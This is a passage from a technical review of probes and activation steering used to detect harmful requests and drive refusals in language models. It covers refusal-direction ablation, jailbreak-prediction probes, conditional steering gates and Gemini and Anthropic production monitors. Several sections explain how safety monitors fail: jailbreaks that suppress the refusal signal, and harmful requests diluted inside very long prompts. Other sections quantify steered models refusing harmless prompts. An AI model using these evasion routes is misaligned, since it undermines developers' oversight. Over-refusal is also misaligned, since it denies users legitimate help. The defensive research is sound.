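steering: x′ = x + αv

ablation: x′ = x − (x · v)v

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. If adding the direction makes the model refuse a recipe request, a large enough push along it can cause a refusal. That doesn't show that the model normally refuses for this reason, since a large steering coefficient α can move activations far from where an ordinary prompt would put them. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. If the model refuses because of the activations' component along the direction, removing that component should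 stop the refusals.

Adding a direction and removing it can give conflicting results. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever the second number in its activation is above 1, and a probe has found the direction (0.98, 0.20), which mostly follows the first number. Adding ten times this direction to a harmless prompt at (0, 0) moves it to (9.8, 2.0), and the model refuses. Removing the direction from a harmful prompt at (2, 2) leaves about (−0.3, 1.5), and the model still refuses. The direction passes the steering test only because it has a small component along the second number, which controls refusal.

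Removing the refusal direction makes models refuse less, and adding it makes them refuse more. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeats an experiment that Arditi and colleagues first ran in 2024. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%, and the model refused no harmless prompts before or after. Most of its refusals therefore depended on that one direction, though those that remained must have had another cause. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to prompts that models normally answer, using one direction for refusals on safety grounds and another for refusals due to missing knowledge. Refusals rose a lot in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma, so a vector that works well in one model family may be weak in another.

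Shah and colleagues got a different result when they removed all 55 of their harm directions at five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had the model answer 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The share of safe replies was 89% before the removal and 91% after. If the model had needed these directions to recognise and refuse harmful requests, safe replies should have become much rarer. Removing only the dominant direction that the 55 share also gave 91%. Steering along that dominant direction, however, cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak called AutoDAN from 94% to 50%. Stronger steering made nearly all replies to JailbreakBench safe, with a minor loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions.

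By these tests, the harm direction is sufficient but not necessary, though the evidence against necessity is fairly weak. Shah and colleagues removed the directions only from the output of the attention step at five of the model's 32 layers, so information about harm could still reach later layers by other routes. The accuracy of their new probes also shows that much of the signal remained.

The steering result has problems too. Shah and colleagues' formula subtracts the direction, whereas Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that adding harmfulness causes refusals. Shah and colleagues found the dominant direction by singular value decomposition, which leaves its sign arbitrary, so the formula doesn't show whether they added or removed harmfulness. They also used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies, and it would presumably classify an incoherent reply as safe.

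Zhao and colleagues' evidence for a separate harmfulness direction also comes from steering. Steering along this direction can change how a model answers a question about harm, which is a more specific effect than making it refuse. Testing whether the model depends on the direction when it handles ordinary requests would require an ablation.

### One signal or several

There may not be a single harm direction. Shah and colleagues' 55 directions were nearly identical, but that may be because the directions shared Alpaca prompts. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that different kinds of harm share some structure but do not converge on one direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A model could well recognise fraud and weapons in different ways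 but refuse both in the same way.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. Because every prompt was an attack, the probes couldn't do well just by recognising harmful requests. They predicted success fairly well for attack methods in their training data but, on most models, poorly for new ones. This suggests that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, and that no single direction marks a successful jailbreak.

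Some of these features are probably not linear. Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the models' behaviour. With a linear probe, they added its direction to the models' activations or subtracted it. A neural network probe has no single direction, so they adjusted the activations until the probe's output reached a chosen value. Changes guided by neural network probes had larger and more reliable effects on whether the models complied. These probes still transferred poorly to new attack methods, so a more flexible probe doesn't make up for attacks missing from the training data.

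### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Developers replace their models often, and an operator would rather not collect labels and fit a new probe each time. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a "distilled" model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model, R1.

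The table shows the results on XSTest. The direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and the angle is how far it turned between the base model and its successor. A new probe is one trained on the successor.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Successor | Angle | AUC of old probe | AUC of new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
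| | | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

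This is possible because changes at right angles to a probe's weight vector don't affect its score. Suppose the gap between the average unsafe and safe prompts is (2, 0) in the base model, and the probe's direction is (1, 0). In the successor the gap becomes (2, 1.4), a turn of 35°. The old probe still measures a gap of 2 and works as well as before, but a new probe could use both components and measure a gap of 2.44. The old probe therefore captures 2/2.44, or 82%, of the separation now available, which equals the cosine of 35°.

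The same rule holds for any two round, equally spread groups of prompts:

separation seen by the old probe = cos θ × separation seen by a new probe

On the distilled models, this rule predicted that the old probes would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. Real groups of prompts don't vary equally in every direction, and if prompts with the same label vary a lot along the newly added part of the gap, a new probe gains little from using it.

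The table fits this account. New probes did better than old ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Reusing the old probes therefore lowered performance, but toxic and benign prompts were also easier to separate in the successors than in their base models, which mostly offset the loss.

Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated them about as much as it rotated the harm direction, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

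Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on smaller models and found one clear case where the base model's harm direction failed on the chat model. The angle between the base and chat models' directions was 18° in Qwen2.5, 17° in Qwen3.5 and 39° in Llama-3.2. In these three, the base model's direction had an AUC at most 0.010 below that of a direction fitted to the chat model. In the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the angle was 73°. At a 1% false-positive rate, the direction fitted to the chat model caught 75.1% of harmful prompts, while the base model's direction caught only 17.5%.

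In Gemma-3, the old direction still had an AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the new one. If the groups were round, the cosine rule would predict an AUC of only about 0.72 for directions 73° apart. An AUC of 0.922 means that the old direction kept about 70% of the available separation, rather than the 29% the rule predicts. The angle therefore overstated the damage to the ranking, and the AUC greatly understated the loss at a strict threshold. A new direction works well in each version of Gemma-3, so the harm signal itself survived, but nobody has explained why Gemma-3 differs from the other families.

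Angles from different studies aren't directly comparable either. Tsatsos rescaled every coordinate before measuring the angles. Without that step, a few very large coordinates dominated the result, and the cosines for a single pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. Running the old probe on labelled prompts in the new model is safer than inferring its performance from an angle.

Such a test should check the threshold. Tsatsos's old probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. An operator might be able to keep the probe's weights but would need to set a new threshold.

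### Steering as a safeguard

Some developers use steering to make a deployed model refuse more harmful requests. The simplest version adds a refusal vector to every prompt's activations. As *AlphaSteer* (2025) notes, this easily makes models refuse harmless prompts too. Conditional steering tries to avoid that by using a probe, or a similar detector, as a gate:

1. The developer computes a refusal vector v, for example the average activation of prompts that the model refuses minus the average of those it answers.
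2. The developer fits a gate that scores a prompt's activations, and chooses a threshold for it.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model processes it and the gate computes its score before the reply begins.
4. If the score is above the threshold, software adds αv to the activations at chosen layers while the model writes its reply. Otherwise the model replies as usual.

The method known as CAST, short for conditional activation steering, works in this way. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, developed a variant meant to produce more helpful refusals. Its refusal vector compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, which removes much of what harmful prompts have in common. Its gate measures how well the prompt's last-token activation h aligns with this vector at each layer:

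score = average over layers of cos(h, v)

Steering starts if the score is positive. A second vector, computed from refusals with and without explanations, encourages the model to explain itself and suggest a safe alternative. At step i of a reply limited to T tokens, the refusal vector's strength is proportional to 1 − √(i/T) and the second vector's to 1 + √(i/T). By a quarter of the maximum length, the refusal vector has fallen to half its initial strength and the second has risen to 1.5 times its initial strength.

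Kwon and colleagues compared three gates on Llama-3.1, using datasets that were not used to build them. CAST's gate fired on many harmless maths problems, and a gate based on Latent Guard missed many harmful prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Kwon and colleagues' own gate separated the datasets more consistently, though they also chose the test. The errors reflect a familiar problem, in which a threshold that works on one set of prompts fails on another.

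Their gate may have a different weakness. It opens when the activations already point towards refusal, which suits the aim of improving refusals that would happen anyway. But Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal signal, so the gate could stay closed on those prompts because the jailbreak had succeeded. A gate based on harmfulness should be less vulnerable to these attacks, but it would need a better detector than Latent Guard.

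### How much a gate helps

*C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested both steering on every prompt and conditional steering with CAST, using six chat models and five kinds of request. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts and of crime-related requests that each model refused.

| Model | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, every prompt steered | Harmless, with gate | Crime, no steering | Crime, every prompt steered | Crime, with gate |
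|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 | 25.0 | 1.8 | 42.2 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.4 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 47.2 | 0.6 | 25.4 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8 | 49.6 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.4 | 22.2 | 3.8 | 32.8 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.4 | 68.0 | 19.4 | 34.8 | 90.2 | 78.4 |

Steering every prompt roughly doubled or tripled refusals of crime-related requests on most models, but it also made them refuse between 22% and 68% of harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate removed nearly all of those unwanted refusals and kept nearly all of the increase in refusals of crime-related requests. It worked less well on the other models.

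Let r₀ be the refusal rate without steering, r₁ the rate when every prompt is steered, and g the share of prompts on which the gate fires. If the gate fires regardless of how a prompt would respond to steering, then

refusal rate with gate = r₀ + g × (r₁ − r₀)

Solving for g gives a rough estimate of the gate's error rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate fired on about 93% of the crime requests and 3% of the harmless prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, it fired on about 86% and 37%. On Llama-3.2-3B, it fired on only about a third of the crime requests and on no harmless prompts. On Llama-3.2-1B, the results with and without the gate are identical, so it apparently fired on everything. The estimates are rough because Kasliwal and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the steering strength may have differed.

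The good result on Llama-3.1-8B seems to conflict with Kwon and colleagues' finding that CAST's gate fires on maths problems in a model of the same family. The test data may explain the difference. Kasliwal and colleagues used the dataset published with CAST, so the gate had probably been fitted to prompts similar to the test prompts, but it had not been fitted to maths problems. If so, the gate, like probes used as filters, performs better on prompts from the same source as its training data than on prompts from other sources.

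Kasliwal and colleagues' own method limits the side effects without a gate. It changes fewer than 5% of a model's weights once, in advance, and needs no steering afterwards. On Gemma-3-4B, the edited model refused 90.8% of crime requests and 2.8% of harmless prompts, far better than CAST, which refused 78.4% and 19.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it refused 83.6% and 2.6%, about the same as CAST, so conditional steering is competitive when the gate works.

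### How the gate's errors reach users

Conditional steering changes a reply only when its gate flags the prompt, so it handles a prompt wrongly whenever the gate misclassifies it. The table shows how many replies would be steered per 1,000 prompts of each kind if the gate were Tsatsos's probe on Llama-3.1-8B at its default threshold, based on how often that probe flagged each kind.

| Kind of prompt | Every prompt steered | Steered with the probe as gate |
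|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench) | 1,000 | 350 |
| Harmful (OR-Bench) | 1,000 | 590 |

The gate is a great improvement for ordinary instructions, leaving 99% of the replies unchanged. It still alters 35% of the replies to harmless prompts that sound alarming, and 410 of the 1,000 harmful prompts get no protection beyond the model's own tendency to refuse. A stronger steering vector wouldn't help with those 410, because the software never adds it for them. It would only make the mistakes on harmless prompts more severe.

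The gate's misses matter more if the model also fails to refuse those prompts. Suppose the model refuses 42% of harmful prompts by itself, as Llama-3.1-8B did with the crime requests. If its refusals were unrelated to the gate's errors, it would answer 58% of the 410 missed prompts, or about 240. But the gate reads the model's own activations, so the model may well fail to refuse the same prompts that the gate misses. In the worst case, it would answer all 410.

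When Kasliwal and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on every prompt, it still answered three quarters of the harmless ones, so a wrongly flagged user may lose less than under a filter that blocks the prompt outright. Refusals are probably more common for harmless prompts that sound alarming, though, since the model is already closer to refusing them without steering. Refusal rates also don't count replies that steering made vaguer or less accurate, and a user who gets one can't tell that a gate was involved.

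Lowering the gate's threshold would protect against more harmful prompts but alter more replies to harmless prompts, and at the lowest setting the gate would steer every prompt. *AlphaSteer* replaces the yes-or-no decision with a graded one. It learns a matrix Δ and adds the vector Δh to each activation h. Training makes Δh close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. There is no threshold to set, but the method still relies on the two kinds of prompt having different activations. A harmless question whose activation resembles those of the malicious training prompts would receive much of the refusal vector, and a harmful request with an unfamiliar style might receive very little.

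## Evidence from production monitors

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published error rates for probes they built to screen traffic to their commercial models. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's monitor for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

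Each monitor covers one narrow subject. The test prompts are mostly private, so outsiders can't check the labels or try other thresholds. But the two companies were able to run tests that few academic researchers can, with prompts of nearly a million tokens and a month of live traffic.

### Cyber misuse on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on four kinds of harmless prompt and five kinds of attack. The harmless prompts included ordinary coding requests and security questions that superficially resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened.

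Each threshold was set to minimise a weighted error, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as 10 points of missed attacks. These weights suit a general chatbot, where attacks are rare, but a company that serves security professionals might want very different ones.

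The table shows error rates in per cent. The first two probes are linear. The attention, MultiMax and rolling attention probes first pass each activation through a small neural network. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies the prompt directly.

| Test set | Mean | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | |
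| Ordinary, short | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Very long | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Over several messages | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 30.5 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
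| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

No classifier was best on every measure. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, did about as well as Gemini on short attacks and raised fewer false alarms on security questions. But it missed about twice as many attacks that developed over several messages as Gemini did, perhaps because the training data contained only 41 such attacks.

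The weighted average error over all the test sets was 2.64% for this probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the results table, a variant of the probe has an error of 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), although Kramár and colleagues write that the variant outperforms all the language models.

Some of these differences rest on very few prompts. The percentages imply that the tests included 61 harmless security conversations, 149 harmless security questions and 231 very long attacks. The 11.5% in the table is seven conversations out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%.

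These results may also understate how accurate linear probes can be. Kramár and colleagues tuned their training procedure for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. When they applied the same procedure to public datasets on other subjects, their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while a logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. A better-fitted linear probe might therefore have made fewer errors on the Gemini data, though better fitting alone would not have solved the problem with long prompts.

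### Why long prompts cause errors

The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of it ordinary code. In the attacks, a short harmful request sat somewhere in that code. A probe that averages its token scores has almost no chance of noticing it. If k harmful tokens score a each and the other tokens score b, the average over N tokens is

mean = b + (k / N) × (a − b)

If a 100-token harmful request scores +5 per token and the surrounding text scores −1 per token, the mean over a 500-token prompt is +0.2, and the probe flags it. Over a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is −0.9993, and the probe misses it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the request raises the mean by only 0.0007, and the means for two harmless codebases could easily differ by more than that.

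An attention probe's learned weights delay the problem without removing it. Suppose each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. The request's share of the total weight is then

150k / (150k + N − k)

This is 97% in the 500-token prompt, so the request determines the score. It is 1.6% in the 900,000-token prompt, and the score is back down to about −0.9.

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. Dilution was therefore the bigger problem at the threshold they used, although they describe the probe's weakness on long prompts as overtriggering, meaning that it flags too many harmless ones. Overtriggering could happen if a few alarming-looking tokens in a large codebase outweighed the rest, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain such tokens.

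Taking a maximum avoids dilution, since harmless text can't lower the score of the highest-scoring token. The MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. But taking a maximum also causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and tokens were independent, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would have a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

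Adding up several maxima makes this worse. The MultiMax probe in the table, which adds up ten maxima, flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. A version that adds up 20 flagged 82%.

The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. A harmful request usually fills at least one whole stretch, so the surrounding code doesn't lower that stretch's average. A single odd token is averaged with nine others. With equal weights, one token at +5 among nine at −1 gives an average of −0.4, which is below zero. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts.

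Training on long prompts also works. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe this way, and it missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much.

The choice of threshold probably contributed to the maximum-based probes' false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts, and a maximum tends to rise with length even when nothing harmful is present. Since these probes missed almost none of the long attacks, a higher threshold for long prompts might have removed many of the false alarms without missing many more attacks. The published error rates are for a single threshold, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

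### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade, using two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
3. If the score is between the two, a language model decides.

The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing, that implies sending about 2% of prompts to Flash.

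These results are promising, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost curve by varying the thresholds on the test data, so its best point somewhat overstates performance. The 8% applies to their mixture of prompts. Live traffic contains far fewer attacks and security questions, so the share of uncertain cases would probably differ.

The research informed Google DeepMind's decision to use misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from the experiments, not from the deployed probes.

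### Anthropic's monitor for whole conversations

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested probes that read only the user's prompt, whereas the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reads the model's reply, producing a new score for each token as the model writes it. The system can therefore stop a reply partway through and use the text written so far as evidence of what the user asked for.

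The probe is linear, but its input is unusually large because it joins the activations from all the model's layers into one vector. In an example Cunningham and colleagues give using Google's open Gemma 3 models, an all-layer probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

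Unlike a probe that scores each prompt once, such a probe has to give a sensible score at every token, even though each training exchange has only one label. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons. The same opening is then labelled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the opening, which would cause constant false alarms.

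Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They smoothed the scores by averaging each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z(t) = [s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − 15)] / 16

One stray token then has little influence unless its neighbours agree. (In use, the probe replaces this with an exponential moving average, which only requires storing one number.)

They also weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the smoothed score says the text is:

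w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all positions u

total loss = Σ w(t) × loss(t)

For example, an exchange might have three positions with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2. The table compares the weighted loss with an ordinary average of the same three losses.

| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

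If the exchange is harmful, the ordinary average heavily penalises the probe's low scores at the first two positions, even though the text there may be harmless. The weighted loss almost ignores those positions and depends mostly on the third, where the probe recognised the harm. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is nearly three times the ordinary one, because a single confident mistake would be enough to cut off a real user's answer.

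Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack Anthropic's safeguards. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. The probe did better than a small language-model classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the smoothing, the weighting or some of the layers made the probe perform worse.

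The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. A threshold that gives a 0.1% false alarm rate on general conversation may not give the same rate on chemists' requests, just as a probe with almost no false alarms on Alpaca can have many on OR-Bench.

### Results on live traffic

In the finished system, the linear probe screens every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores:

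final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Unlike Google DeepMind's cascade, this one never blocks anything based on the probe's score alone, so even a confident false positive gets a second check.

Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. A shadow deployment normally scores live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. More than 99% of the probe's escalations therefore ended without a flag, so the probe would have been unusable as a stand-alone filter at that threshold.

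The 0.05% includes all flagged exchanges, even any that really were harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, instead describes it as a refusal rate on harmless queries, which would exclude those. If harmful exchanges are very rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, and it is lower if some of the flags were correct. That is excellent compared with most rates in the research literature. But the figure doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the monitor missed, or what share of the 500 flags were mistakes, which could be nearly all of them or only a minority.

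Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for the system it published in 2025, a drop of 87%. This exaggerates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues also report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of that earlier system, which makes the drop about a third. Two other designs they tried used more compute and had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. Each system had its own threshold, though, and raising the threshold lowers any classifier's flag rate.

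The new system's clearest advantage is that it needs about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange. It adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Part of the reduction comes from the probe, which sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and so can cut that stage's computation by a factor of at most 18. The rest comes from newer models and more efficient software.

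### Why a weak first stage can be enough

A made-up example with similar rates shows how the two stages work together. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful. The probe escalates 95% of those and 5.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage then flags 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.8% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
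| Escalated by the probe | 95 | 54,995 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 90 | 440 |

Only about one in 580 exchanges that the probe escalates is harmful, compared with about one in six of those still flagged after the second stage. The complete system catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.044% of harmless ones. The probe alone has a false-positive rate more than 100 times higher.

The total cost, as Cunningham and colleagues calculate it, is

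cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. They use illustrative costs of 0.1% of the main model's computation for a probe and 25% for a large classifier. With f at 5.5%, the cascade costs about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the large classifier on everything.

The first stage therefore needs a high true-positive rate much more than a low false-positive rate, because the second stage can correct a false alarm but never receives an exchange that the probe has passed. If the probe caught only 60% of harmful exchanges, the system couldn't catch more than 60%, however good the second classifier was. A developer would choose a much lower threshold for this probe than for a filter that blocks prompts directly. These rates describe fixed sets of prompts, so they don't measure how well the system would catch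 determined adversaries who keep adjusting their requests until one gets through.

A weak first stage can make a strong classifier more accurate. Suppose the classifier alone catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and a lenient probe escalates 98% of harmful and 20% of harmless exchanges to it. If the two make their mistakes independently, the cascade catches 93% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only 0.2% of harmless ones. If the probe instead escalated every harmless exchange that the classifier would wrongly flag, the false-positive rate would stay at 1%, and the cascade would save money without improving accuracy.

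Cunningham and colleagues saw this benefit in 2025, when some of their cascades slightly outperformed the strongest classifier alone. The 2026 results support the explanation. On the attack data, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe and the classifier also worked better than averaging the two language-model classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these averages on the test set, but that probably didn't matter much, because equal weights did nearly as well.

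This suggests that probes can be useful even where a text classifier is more accurate. A guard model was more accurate than the probe in several of the earlier comparisons, but those comparisons don't measure whether the probe catches toxic prompts that the guard model misses, which is what matters when a developer can use both.

### False alarms from scientific vocabulary

The higher false-alarm rate on harmless science affects the people most likely to need detailed scientific answers. A second-stage classifier can clear their requests, but in Anthropic's system the probe still has more than half the weight in the final score. If both scores were on the same scale and the threshold were zero, a request that scored 4 on the probe and −4 on the classifier would still be flagged.

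In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, studied why streaming probes make this mistake. Their main baseline was the smoothed, loss-weighted probe just described, trained on open models. It wrongly flagged a description of how laboratory robots handle bacterial samples and a novelist's request for names for fictional diseases, which mentioned "Neo-Ebola".

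The standard remedy is to add harmless scientific text to the training data, but He et al. point out that Anthropic's probe had already been trained on plenty of it. They attribute the problem to the loss function, which concentrates on the few highest-scoring places in a text, so a handful of technical terms can determine the probe's output.

Their alternative has two parts. The probe still averages its scores over windows of 16 tokens, but the score for the whole exchange is now the average of the eight highest windows:

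exchange score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈) / 8

During training, they also penalise harmless exchanges whose window scores vary a lot, so that the probe learns not to produce isolated peaks on innocent text. They don't apply the penalty to harmful exchanges, because most of the text there may be innocent and the probe should produce a peak. Applying the penalty to both classes usually lowered performance.

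Averaging the eight highest window scores is stricter than relying on a single window, but it doesn't quite require several pieces of evidence to agree, although He and colleagues say it does. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises the scores of 16 windows and could account for all eight of the highest. In effect, the formula requires one stretch of about 23 tokens to look suspicious on average.

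The improvement on biology was large. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, but the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 35.55% (probably percentage points, which He and colleagues use for their other gains). The area under the curve on a logarithmic scale of false-positive rates rose from 65.4% to 82.2%. Changing the pooling accounted for about 13 of those 17 points, and the penalty accounted for the rest.

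These averages combine an easy test, where the harmless exchanges are random WildChat conversations, with a hard one, where both classes are conversations about biology. On Qwen3-8B, the log-scale score rose from 86.7% to 94.1% on the easy test, and the reported averages imply a rise from about 35% to 67% on the hard one. Most of the gain therefore came from better separating harmful from harmless biology conversations, which was the aim, though a score of 67% still leaves many errors.

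The gains on chemistry were smaller, about 2 to 3 points on the three main models. Where the probe read from the model mattered more. Most researchers read the residual stream, but He and colleagues scored 7 to 12 points higher on chemistry by reading the output of the MLP step before the model adds it to that stream. On biology, the place they read from made less difference, and the best choice depended on the model. He and colleagues appear to have made some of these choices by comparing results on the test sets, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new test data.

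To test the effect of vocabulary directly, He and colleagues generated 448 harmless prompts, each containing one of 64 alarming biological terms in an innocent setting, such as a crossword clue or a translation. All the probes did worse on these than on the main biology tests. The new probe's AUC was higher than the old one's by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 points on Qwen. The performance of a language model fine-tuned as a classifier fell about as much as that of the probes, so a text classifier used as a second stage may well repeat some of the probe's mistakes.

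Neither part of the method helps much when a harmless conversation is technical throughout, because the suspicious vocabulary is spread across it and many windows score highly together. He and colleagues report continuing errors on long professional discussions and on requests for advice about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the aim is to spread a disease.

### False alarms on newer models

Both companies have since released newer models, and error rates measured for a monitor on an older model may not hold on a newer one. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests what happens when developers update a model but keep the old probe and threshold. Harmless updates changed the false-positive rate but barely changed AUC. Similarly, Tsatsos's old probes ranked prompts well on successor models but flagged more harmless ones.

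Checking AUC after each update missed most of the failures. A better check was to run the updated model on a trusted set of harmless prompts and count how many the old threshold flagged. A general test for changes in the activations also caught most failures, but it flagged about half of the updates that had done no damage.

Anthropic has continued to use probes. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 use a probe to screen the activations of all traffic and pass flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that its safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, a more capable model released in June 2026, except that Opus 5 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5 therefore probably uses a similar cascade for cybersecurity, and perhaps for biology.

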